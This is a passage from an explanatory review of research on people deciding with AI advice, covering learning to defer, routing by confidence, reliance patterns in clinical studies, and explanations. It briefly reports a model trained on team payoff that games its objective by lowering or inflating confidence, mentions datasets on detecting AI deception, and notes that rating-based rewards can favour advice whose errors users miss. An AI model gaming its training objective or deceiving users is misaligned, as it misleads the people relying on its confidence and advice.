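Each bracket measures how well she tells right advice from wrong, the first when the AI raises an alarm and the second when it gives an all-clear. False alarms are the better errors for her as long as the first bracket is larger. If *a* is 40 percentage points higher than *b*, the three models are equally good, and if the gap is wider, their ranking reverses. A user who rejects 60% of alarms and 20% of all-clears, whether they are right or wrong, isn't judging the advice at all, and her team gets 55% with any of the three models.

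A team can do better with a less accurate model. Suppose a fourth model makes 12 false alarms and one miss, so it is right on 27 of the 40 cases, or 67.5%. If the user never rejects right advice, the team gets 34.4 cases right, or 86%. That is slightly more than the team gets with the balanced model, which is right 75% of the time on its own.

### The argument against choosing the most accurate model

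The general argument has four premises, and each can fail:

1. A team's accuracy depends on which of the AI's errors the user corrects and how much right advice she rejects. This makes no difference if she accepts everything, because the team is then exactly as accurate as the AI.
2. The user judges some kinds of advice better than others, and the developer can find out which. If she is equally good at judging all of it, moving the errors around gains nothing. If the developer measured the wrong users, it may do harm.
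3. The developer can't make the model accurate everywhere and has to choose where it will fail. This stops being true when there is enough data and computing power to make the model right on both kinds of case.
4. The user will treat the new model's advice as she treated the old one's. She may not. Someone who sees nine false alarms among 28 alarms may start to ignore the other 19.

If all four conditions hold, giving up some of the model's own accuracy can be worthwhile. Researchers have tried to do this in training as well as by tuning.

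### Training for the team's payoff

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained models to maximise what a team earns. Their imagined user either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the case herself. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving a case costs λ in time and effort. If she is right with probability *a* when she solves a case, she should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

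*c* = *a* − λ/(1 + β).

In the main experiments, the user is always right when she solves a case herself, β is 1 and λ is 0.5, so *c* is 75%. When the AI's confidence is below that threshold, she solves the case and earns 0.5, whatever the AI recommended. When it is above the threshold, the team's expected payoff is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the AI assigns to the right answer.

Raising *p* from 55% to 70% does not change the team's payoff, because the user solves the case either way. Raising it from 70% to 90% lifts the payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. Ordinary training rewards both improvements, but training on the payoff rewards only the second. It can therefore focus on cases where *p* can be raised above the threshold and neglect those where the model will stay unsure.

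The researchers tested the method on four real datasets, with the user's behaviour calculated from the rule above. These are the results for simple linear models, before and after the change in training:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Credit risk (German data) | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
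| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

The expected payoff is calculated as if the model's probabilities were accurate. The actual payoff, which depends on whether the accepted answers were right, fell on all four tasks, and did so again when the researchers used a small neural network.

In two of the tasks, the new payoff is exactly 0.5, which is what the user earns by solving every case alone. On the FICO data, the model had learned to assign low confidence to every prediction. The ordinary model had been earning the team 0.575, so the result is not the improvement in expected payoff that it appears to be.

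Bansal and colleagues describe this as a known mismatch between what training optimises and what people care about. If the AI is right and the user accepts its answer, the team earns 1 whether the AI was 80% or 99% confident. But the expected payoff is 0.6 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, so training can raise it by making the model more confident. The mismatch remained when the researchers searched exhaustively through linear models on simplified data, so poor optimisation wasn't the only cause. The method did raise the actual payoff from 0.593 to 0.654 on an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea. The study is good evidence that training can shift a model's accuracy towards the cases where users rely on it, but not that doing so helps on real tasks.

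### Weighting cases by human confidence

*Give Weight to Human Reactions*, a 2023 machine-learning workshop paper, proposed the simpler method of giving some training cases more weight than others. People tend to follow advice when they are unsure of their own answer, so the model should be most accurate on those cases. Each case gets a weight of 1 − *C*, where *C* is a person's confidence on it. A picture that people classify with 50% confidence counts ten times as much as one they classify with 95% confidence.

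Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, show that this weight is the best choice if people's thresholds for taking advice are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They also tested it on people. The task was to classify pictures of five everyday objects and five breeds of dog. In a pilot study, 206 people classified 500 of the pictures without help, and the researchers used the level of agreement on each picture as a stand-in for confidence. A second network then estimated confidence for the rest of the 9,446 training pictures. In the main experiment, 130 people classified 18 pictures each with advice from either a standard model or a weighted one:

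| | People alone (pilot) | Standard model alone | Weighted model alone | Team with standard model | Team with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dog breeds | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All pictures | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

This is the clearest evidence from real users for the argument. The weighted model was six points less accurate than the standard one, but its users were seven points more accurate. The model was bad at recognising objects, but people mostly ignored it on that task because they could recognise objects such as a golf ball themselves.

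To get this result, the researchers stopped training both models at about 65% accuracy, because fully trained models would have been so accurate that people had little to add. The experiment therefore shows what to do when a model can't be made very accurate. The winning team also beat the standard model alone by only two points, which could be chance.

In simulations, Mahmood and colleagues compared their method, which weights cases by people's confidence, with weighting cases by how often people are right. Their method worked better when people were overconfident or underconfident, since a person who is confidently wrong won't take the advice.

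### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a system learns from data which cases to route to a person. An older method, rejection learning, hands over a case whenever the model isn't confident enough, regardless of whether the person would do better.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. Suppose the model is right on 70 of 100 such cases and the doctor on 60, while on 100 ordinary cases the model is right on 85 and the doctor on 95. If the doctor takes every case on which the model is less than 80% confident, the doctor receives the cases without pigment and the model keeps the ordinary ones, so the pair gets 60 + 85 = 145 right. Sending each group to whoever is better at it gives 70 + 95 = 165.

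To learn such a division, Madras and colleagues train the system on the loss

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × person's loss,

where *s* is 1 if the system hands over the case and 0 if it doesn't. Rejection learning puts a fixed penalty in place of the person's loss. The researchers prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person is equally good on every case.

The researchers tested the method with simulated decision-makers. In one experiment on predicting reoffending, the simulated judge was given data on which defendants had later reoffended violently, but the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. This made the judge less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems were still more accurate than either, because they learned to defer to the judge more often on older defendants, where it was reliable. No real judge has such data, so the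 experiment shows only that the method can find this kind of pattern when one exists.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made the method easier to use by treating "defer" as one more possible answer:

1. Collect training cases with the right answer and the expert's answer to each.
2. Give the classifier an extra output for "defer", beside its outputs for the ordinary answers. Scale the outputs so that they add up to 1.
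3. Train it on the loss −log(output for the right answer) − *e* × log(output for "defer"), where *e* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not.
4. On a new case, take the largest output. If it is "defer", the expert decides.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads the system to follow the best possible rule, deferring whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. For example, if the best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the two outputs settle at 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the system defers.

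The guarantee may not hold when the model is simple. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) reports that training with this loss can fail to find a perfect division of labour even when the model is capable of one, and proposes other losses that avoid the problem.

In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average online worker by drawing from real workers' classifications of 10,000 small photographs from ten categories. About 50 workers had classified each photograph. The simulated worker was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a method that trains the classifier first and then compares its confidence with the worker's. The combined system left 52% of the photographs to the classifier, which was right on 99.2% of them.

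The combined system scores about one percentage point higher than the worker alone, with half the human labour. But the researchers deliberately used a smaller network for these photographs and left out a standard training aid. They note that a fully trained network of this kind reaches 96.2% alone, almost exactly the combined system's score. Learning to defer helped more when data were scarce. With 2,000 training pictures and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories, it reached 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the confidence method.

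A router can also make a system less fair than either of its members. In one test, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive more often than other tweets, and the gap between the two error rates was 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap for a simulated expert was 0.03. When the confidence method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 0.449, and the new method didn't do significantly better.

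### Training the model and the router together

When a system learns what to hand over, the model no longer needs to be good at those cases. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, measured how much this is worth. They compared two approaches. In the first, they trained a model to be as accurate as possible and then trained a rule for when to ask a person. In the second, they trained the model and the rule together. One version of the joint loss is

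ℓ(*y*, *qh* + (1 − *q*)*m*) + *cq*.

Here *y* is the right answer, *h* the person's recorded answer, *m* the model's prediction and *c* the cost of asking. The number *q*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the system favours asking the person, and ℓ is an ordinary loss applied to the blended answer. When *q* is close to 1, the model's prediction hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on the other cases.

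The researchers needed a person's answer to every training case, but nobody had to answer anything new, because recorded answers were enough. One task was to sort galaxies into five types, using 10,000 training examples with one volunteer's answer each. The other was to find breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes, for which they had only 127 slides with answers from pathologists working under time pressure. The table gives results for a version that estimates, before asking, how much a person's answer would be worth. It shows the average reduction in total loss from joint training, where total loss includes the cost of asking:

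| Model | Galaxies | Lymph nodes | Lymph nodes, missed cancers count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 38.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Two layers, 20 units | – | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | – | – |

Joint training helped simple models most. If a model can't learn the whole task, it helps to focus its training on a particular part, but a more capable model can learn most of the task anyway. On the slides, joint training still helped somewhat when missed cancers counted double, perhaps because even a capable model then can't avoid some errors without making others.

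Joint training also shifted the model's errors toward slides that pathologists almost always got right. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained model on none. However, the group had only about 13 slides, and joint training reduced the overall loss by 2%.

### Users who change, many users and costly labels

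All these methods fit a model to people's past behaviour, and people may behave differently once the model changes. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) notes that most earlier work on training AI to collaborate assumed that people behave the same way whatever the AI does. Retraining can also produce the incompatible updates described earlier.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* builds one such change into its simulated users. They follow their own judgement when they are confident. When they aren't, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. A model that neglects easy cases therefore loses its users' trust and can't help with the hard ones. The proposed solution is to train one model to agree with people where they are confident and another to be right where they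 aren't, and to show the advice of whichever is more confident. On the same pictures of objects and dogs, with users who are right 65.1% of the time alone, the results were:

| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained on cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, switching between them | 82.6% | 75.1% |

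Together, the two models are by far the most accurate AI in the table, so this isn't an example of a less accurate AI making a better team. The pair alone also beats its team with a person by more than seven points, so anyone free to use it without a person would do better that way.

The model in the second row improves the simulated team by less than one point, although a similar model improved teams with real users by seven. The simulated users may lose trust too easily, or the real users may have seen too few pictures (18) to lose theirs. An experiment that followed people over weeks could settle this.

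A second objection is that one model usually serves many people. Suppose a colleague of the user in the tuning example has the opposite strengths, overturning 20% of false alarms and 60% of misses. With the model tuned for the first user, that user reaches 89% but the colleague reaches only 81%, while both reach 85% with the balanced model. Tuning fixes this easily, because the same model can run with a different threshold for each user. Retraining a model for each user is much harder, partly because few people have answered thousands of cases.

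*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that learns when to defer to an expert from a small set of that expert's past decisions. One network summarises the expert's habits in these decisions as a list of numbers. A second network uses the summary to predict how the expert would answer other cases, and the system learns from these predictions when to defer. This greatly reduces the number of labels needed, and the system can adapt to a new expert from only a few of their decisions. However, the predictions are limited by the sample, and a doctor's rare but serious mistakes may not appear among a few dozen cases.

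Mozannar and Sontag's experiment used a similar shortcut. They had human answers for only 5,000 of their training pictures, so they predicted where people would err on the other 50,000. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. That would suit the dog pictures, where most people struggle with the same breeds, but it would suit radiologists less well if their weaknesses differ.

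### Large models and simulated users

The largest AI models cost so much to train that few organisations could retrain one for a particular team. They can instead train a router, which can be a separate, smaller model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) includes a two-stage method that leaves an existing model unchanged and trains only the rule for handing cases to one of several experts, which can be people or other models. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also trains a router, and adds a fee for each expert so that routing depends on both a specialist's accuracy and the price of their time. Leaving the main model unchanged gives up the benefit of joint training, but the results of Wilder and colleagues suggest that this benefit is small when the model is capable.

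Developers can also train a language model to work with people in general. Conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a second language model to play the user. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way. They simulated how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewarded replies that led to task success and an engaging conversation, with a penalty for length. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%.

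Training a model with a simulated user works only if the simulation is realistic. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model with different simulators and asked 283 people which assistant they preferred. When the simulator was a language model told to act like a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time when the simulator had learned from real users' messages. The researchers think role-played users are too cooperative and too clear about what they want. Wu and colleagues found benefits even with a role-played user, possibly because they trained and tested their model on the same kind of writing task.

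More recent work tries to give the simulated user an internal state. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains an assistant with help from a teacher model that can see the simulated state behind the user's messages. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user also rates the assistant, and the ratings serve as the reward.

It is unclear whether any of this would help with AI-advised decisions. The two studies with people measured satisfaction, time and preference, but not whether participants got more answers right. When Suh and colleagues scored their assistants on a set of real requests, the realistic simulator gave a clear advantage in creative writing and editing, but no significant advantage in mathematics or coding, where answers are right or wrong. High ratings can also reward bad advice, because users have no reason to mark down mistakes they don't notice.

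The mathematics part of CollabLLM comes closer to what a decision-maker needs, because its reward depended on whether the conversation ended in the right solution. With simulated users, the best version solved 16.5% of 200 hard problems, eight more than the same model simply told to ask more questions (12.5%). The mathematics version was not tested with real people.

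## When users accept advice and when they correct it

A model that suits its users helps only if they use its advice well. They have to give up their own answer when the model is right, and keep it or find a better one when the model is wrong. How well they do this depends partly on what they see with the advice and on whether they have already committed to an answer.

### Eight patterns of reliance

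To study this, researchers record whether the person's first answer was right, whether the AI was right and whether the final answer was right. Campagner and colleagues write 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in that order, which gives eight patterns:

| Pattern | First answer | AI | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that the AI shared |
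| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer that the AI shared |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted right advice |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found a right answer that neither had at first |
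| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong along with the AI |

The team is right in the four patterns that end in 1, and the AI is right in the four with a 1 in the middle. Patterns 111 and 011 belong to both groups, so they cancel out when we subtract one accuracy from the other. If each pattern stands for its share of cases, then

team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = (101 + 001) − (010 + 110).

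The first bracket contains the AI errors that the team corrected, and the second contains the correct AI answers that it rejected. The team beats the AI only if its corrections outnumber these rejections. Similarly, it beats the person alone only if 011 + 001 exceeds 100 + 110.

If the person always keeps an answer that she and the AI share, patterns 110 and 001 cannot occur on yes-or-no questions. The team then beats the AI if 101 > 010, and beats the person if 011 > 100. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

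The condition is harder to meet when the AI is very accurate. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the correction rate (the share of its errors on which the final answer is right) and *r* the share of its right answers on which the final answer is wrong. The team beats the AI if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*.

Suppose a user rejects 5% of an AI's correct advice. To outperform an AI that is right 80% of the time, she must correct more than 20% of its errors. At 90% accuracy she must correct more than 45%, and at 95% accuracy more than 95%. At 96%, she can't outperform the AI even if she corrects every error.

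Many researchers aim for "appropriate reliance". Campagner and colleagues define this as accepting the AI's advice more often than not when the user starts out wrong and the AI is right, and rejecting it more often than not when the user starts out right and the AI is wrong. But a user can meet both conditions and still do worse than the AI. Suppose she starts out wrong and the AI is right in 50 cases, and she accepts its advice in 30 of them. In another 15 cases she starts out right and the AI is wrong, and she rejects its advice in 10. She ends up right in 40 of these 65 cases, compared with 15 on her own and 50 for the AI.

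### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted these patterns in seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The spine and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and the other five used simulated ones. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published counts, give the two sides of the condition for beating the AI:

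| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | AI errors corrected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
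| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Three of the seven teams were complementary, and in all three the doctors were more accurate than the AI to begin with. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same tendency across many more experiments.

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap". They suggest that users come to rely too heavily on a much stronger AI and stop catching its mistakes.

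Doctors in the four failed studies resisted wrong advice at least as well as those in most of the successful studies, which suggests that the failures had another cause. When doctors were right at first and then saw wrong advice, they kept their right answer 85 to 91% of the time in the failed studies, compared with 64%, 78% and 90% in the three successful ones.

They were much worse at accepting good advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they reached the right answer only 16 to 41% of the time, compared with 77% in the colorectal study and 81% in the spine study. In the bleeding study, the figure was 37%. All else equal, it would have had to exceed 65% for the team to beat the AI.

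The trap therefore looks more like underreliance. A stronger AI is right more often, so a doctor who usually sticks to her first answer rejects more correct advice. The counts can't rule out another kind of erosion, in which doctors take less care over their first answer because they know advice is coming.

In the ulcerative colitis study, doctors rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it (345 times versus 174), so they failed the first test of appropriate reliance. The doctors and AI together still outperformed either alone, because the doctors were right on many cases that the AI got wrong, and they usually kept their answers.

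These seven studies were run separately rather than as one controlled experiment, and in five of them the researchers chose where the AI would fail. The three endoscopy studies with simulated AI came from one project with 274 participants. The seven studies are better evidence of how teams can fall short than of how often a strong AI makes them do so.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Campagner and colleagues recommend making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The doctors in all seven studies did this, but four of the teams still performed worse than the AI alone. Answering first may make people more likely to keep their answer, whether it is right or wrong.

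Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs they call cognitive forcing, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants were online workers who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the cognitive forcing designs, participants had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

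The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the correction rate, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions and, judging from the figures, forcing lowered accuracy on the rest by about five percentage points. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a delay or a button. Participants also tended to like and trust a design less when it led them to do better on the AI's errors.

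AI advice can also make people less likely to decline a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any of them. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while people who could ask an AI declined 3% of the time. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared unrequested.

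To make the advice wrong, the researchers chose details that their model nearly always got wrong, and in some experiments they wrote wrong answers beforehand. The fall in accuracy, from 28% to 10% in one experiment, therefore doesn't show how people would do with a normal AI. With good advice, answering is often better than declining. Still, people's average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 while their accuracy fell.

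Payments and reminders made people with AI slightly more willing to decline to answer. When they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question, they declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, compared with 41% for people without AI under the same rules. For a doctor, "I don't know" often means ordering another test or asking a colleague, so losing that response could cause harm that the eight patterns don't include.

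### Explanations and acceptance

Explanations could help users decide which AI advice to accept, because bad reasoning may reveal a wrong answer. Many early studies found that people did better with explained advice than without AI, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them choose. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people accept more of its advice would therefore have raised their scores, whether or not they could tell good advice from bad.

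The researchers therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. About 100 people took part in each condition of each task, and they learned the right answer after every item. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

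Everyone with AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw one of these:

- **An explanation of the AI's answer.** For reviews, the interface highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.
- **Explanations of the two likeliest answers.** The second one gave people a case against the recommendation.
- **An adaptive explanation.** It covered only the AI's answer when confidence was high, and both answers when it was low.

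All the teams were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and on beer reviews accuracy was 88% with the AI's explanations. Explanations written by a person did no better, although 70% of those who saw the adaptive version on beer reviews found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence.

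On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the average hid both effects. Because the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, a gain of one percentage point on those cancels a loss of about five points on the other eight. A study that reports only overall accuracy can easily miss a large rise in overreliance.

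Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. After a few obvious errors, they may have learned to ignore the AI.

The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but this didn't significantly raise their accuracy. On the reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the less confident half, so low confidence was a useful warning. But the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in that half, so a user who rejected all its recommendations there would discard more right answers than wrong ones.

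These participants received feedback throughout. Berger and colleagues later linked feedback to better results from explained advice, but it evidently isn't enough to make every kind of explanation useful. Highlighted words show what influenced the model, but a reader who already understands the review may learn nothing from them about whether the model's answer is right.

### Evidence without a verdict

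An AI can also help without recommending an answer. Jain and colleagues tested this in the fact-checking study described earlier. Sending people the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident had raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with those sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were.

For each sentence, the AI searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 sentences:

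| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but their correction rate was far below that of unaided people. Showing only the evidence was the one form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong.

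The verdict did so much damage partly because the sentences chosen were the ones on which the AI was least confident. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them, so its reasoning was often a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion. Quotations from web pages can be true and relevant even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, and they let raters draw their own.

Telling people that the AI was unsure did not make them cautious enough, even with several on-screen warnings that it could be wrong. Raters who saw only a verdict and a low confidence score were also significantly less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. A verdict without a score lowered accuracy too, but not significantly. The two results may differ only by chance, so it isn't clear that the score itself made things worse.

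Two other remedies also failed. One group saw the AI argue for both possible verdicts. They didn't overrely on it, but nor did they benefit when it was right, perhaps because there was so much to read. In another test, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still overrelied on them, even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right.

Routing the 280 sentences to people with evidence and the rest to the AI gave a total accuracy of 91.3%. Some of the two-point gain over unassisted people probably came from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with practised people, routing scored 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence.

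By then, unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and the full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that help has to change as people improve. Practised raters could probably find good evidence themselves, so the assistant had less new information to offer, but a wrong verdict could mislead them as easily as before. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the new information became less valuable while the loss from using it badly remained.

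### Similar accuracy with fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues looked for the same effects on a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception by an AI, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and checking facts. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The opportunity for committees of three people to correct Sonnet was 12.7%, so the committees could have helped a lot.

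The researchers tried two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered three candidate answers in random order, each with a short argument but no confidence score. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The results compare committees with and without help:

| | No help | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
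|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on Sonnet's errors | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy on Gemini's errors | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Change on items the model got right | – | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

With the three candidates, overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of items on which people could correct Sonnet fell by almost half, from 12.7% to about 7%. People gained right answers mainly on items Sonnet already got right and lost them on items it got wrong. An organisation that could use Sonnet's answers anyway is therefore worse off, because Sonnet's answers already provide the gains and people correct fewer of its errors.

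Offering alternatives did not make people choose among them carefully. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% on a dataset about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. The smaller questions often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

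In one item, a plausible argument from Sonnet led raters to the wrong answer. A user had asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to say which of two nearly identical replies the user had preferred. The preferred reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three raters who worked without help chose it. Sonnet argued that the question about the film was out of place, and all three raters who read that argument chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor Sonnet could see the earlier conversation, so they couldn't check whether the film had come up before.

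The comparison between conditions was observational. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. But a difference in skill alone wouldn't easily explain the results. A weaker group should do worse on all kinds of items, but the assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if people moved towards the model's answers.

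Another weakness is that the researchers sometimes judged a model on different answers from the ones it gave people as advice. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. On one, a set of factual questions, the three candidates lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of that loss probably came from worse advice rather than from a general tendency to defer.

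### Why routing worked in one study and not the other

Shi and colleagues also tested routing, with and without assistance, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, routing by confidence raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

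One difference between the two studies is the quality of the confidence scores. Jain and colleagues ran their AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid answers that agreed with the majority. As this share fell, the AI's accuracy fell much faster than people's, so people were better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low. Shi and colleagues used the models' own stated confidence or the agreement among five answers. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where chance is 50%. Agreement within the human committees was higher for the right answer only 64% of the time.

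The mix of tasks also matters. The fact-checking study needed a single cut-off for one task, while the later study fitted its rules to several datasets at once, and low confidence did not mean the same thing in all of them. In disagreements where one party was right, people were right in 33 of 50 cases when Sonnet gave inconsistent answers about cultural knowledge, but in only 11 of 28 when it gave inconsistent answers to reasoning puzzles. A rule that sends uncertain cases to people therefore helps with cultural questions but does harm with reasoning puzzles.

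The models were also sometimes confidently wrong. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time to some unsafe instructions for the household robot, and for this reason alone the team missed 39 corrections that people could have made. Across the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, three routers all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with only 3 or 4% on the other five datasets. One router used confidence, and the other two asked a language model to judge from the question who should answer it.

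The two studies also measured success differently. Jain and colleagues compared routing with the AI alone on one set of sentences, and chose the cut-off using those same sentences. Shi and colleagues used a harder test for their average of −0.3 points, comparing routing with whichever party was better on each dataset. When they pooled all 3,163 test items, sending each one to the more confident of Sonnet and an unassisted committee gave 67.9%, a small complementary gain over Sonnet alone (67.0%) and the committees (64.6%). A perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

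## How to evaluate AI-assisted decisions

Most published scores for AI models come from tests of the model alone, so they can be a poor guide to how well people will decide with its help. One reason, according to Amin and colleagues, is that a benchmark measures how valuable the AI's answers are by themselves, but the AI's value as an adviser depends on what those answers add to what the person already knows. A benchmark also gives the model the whole question in a tidy form, whereas a user has to decide what to ask and what to do with the reply.

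### From benchmark questions to conversations

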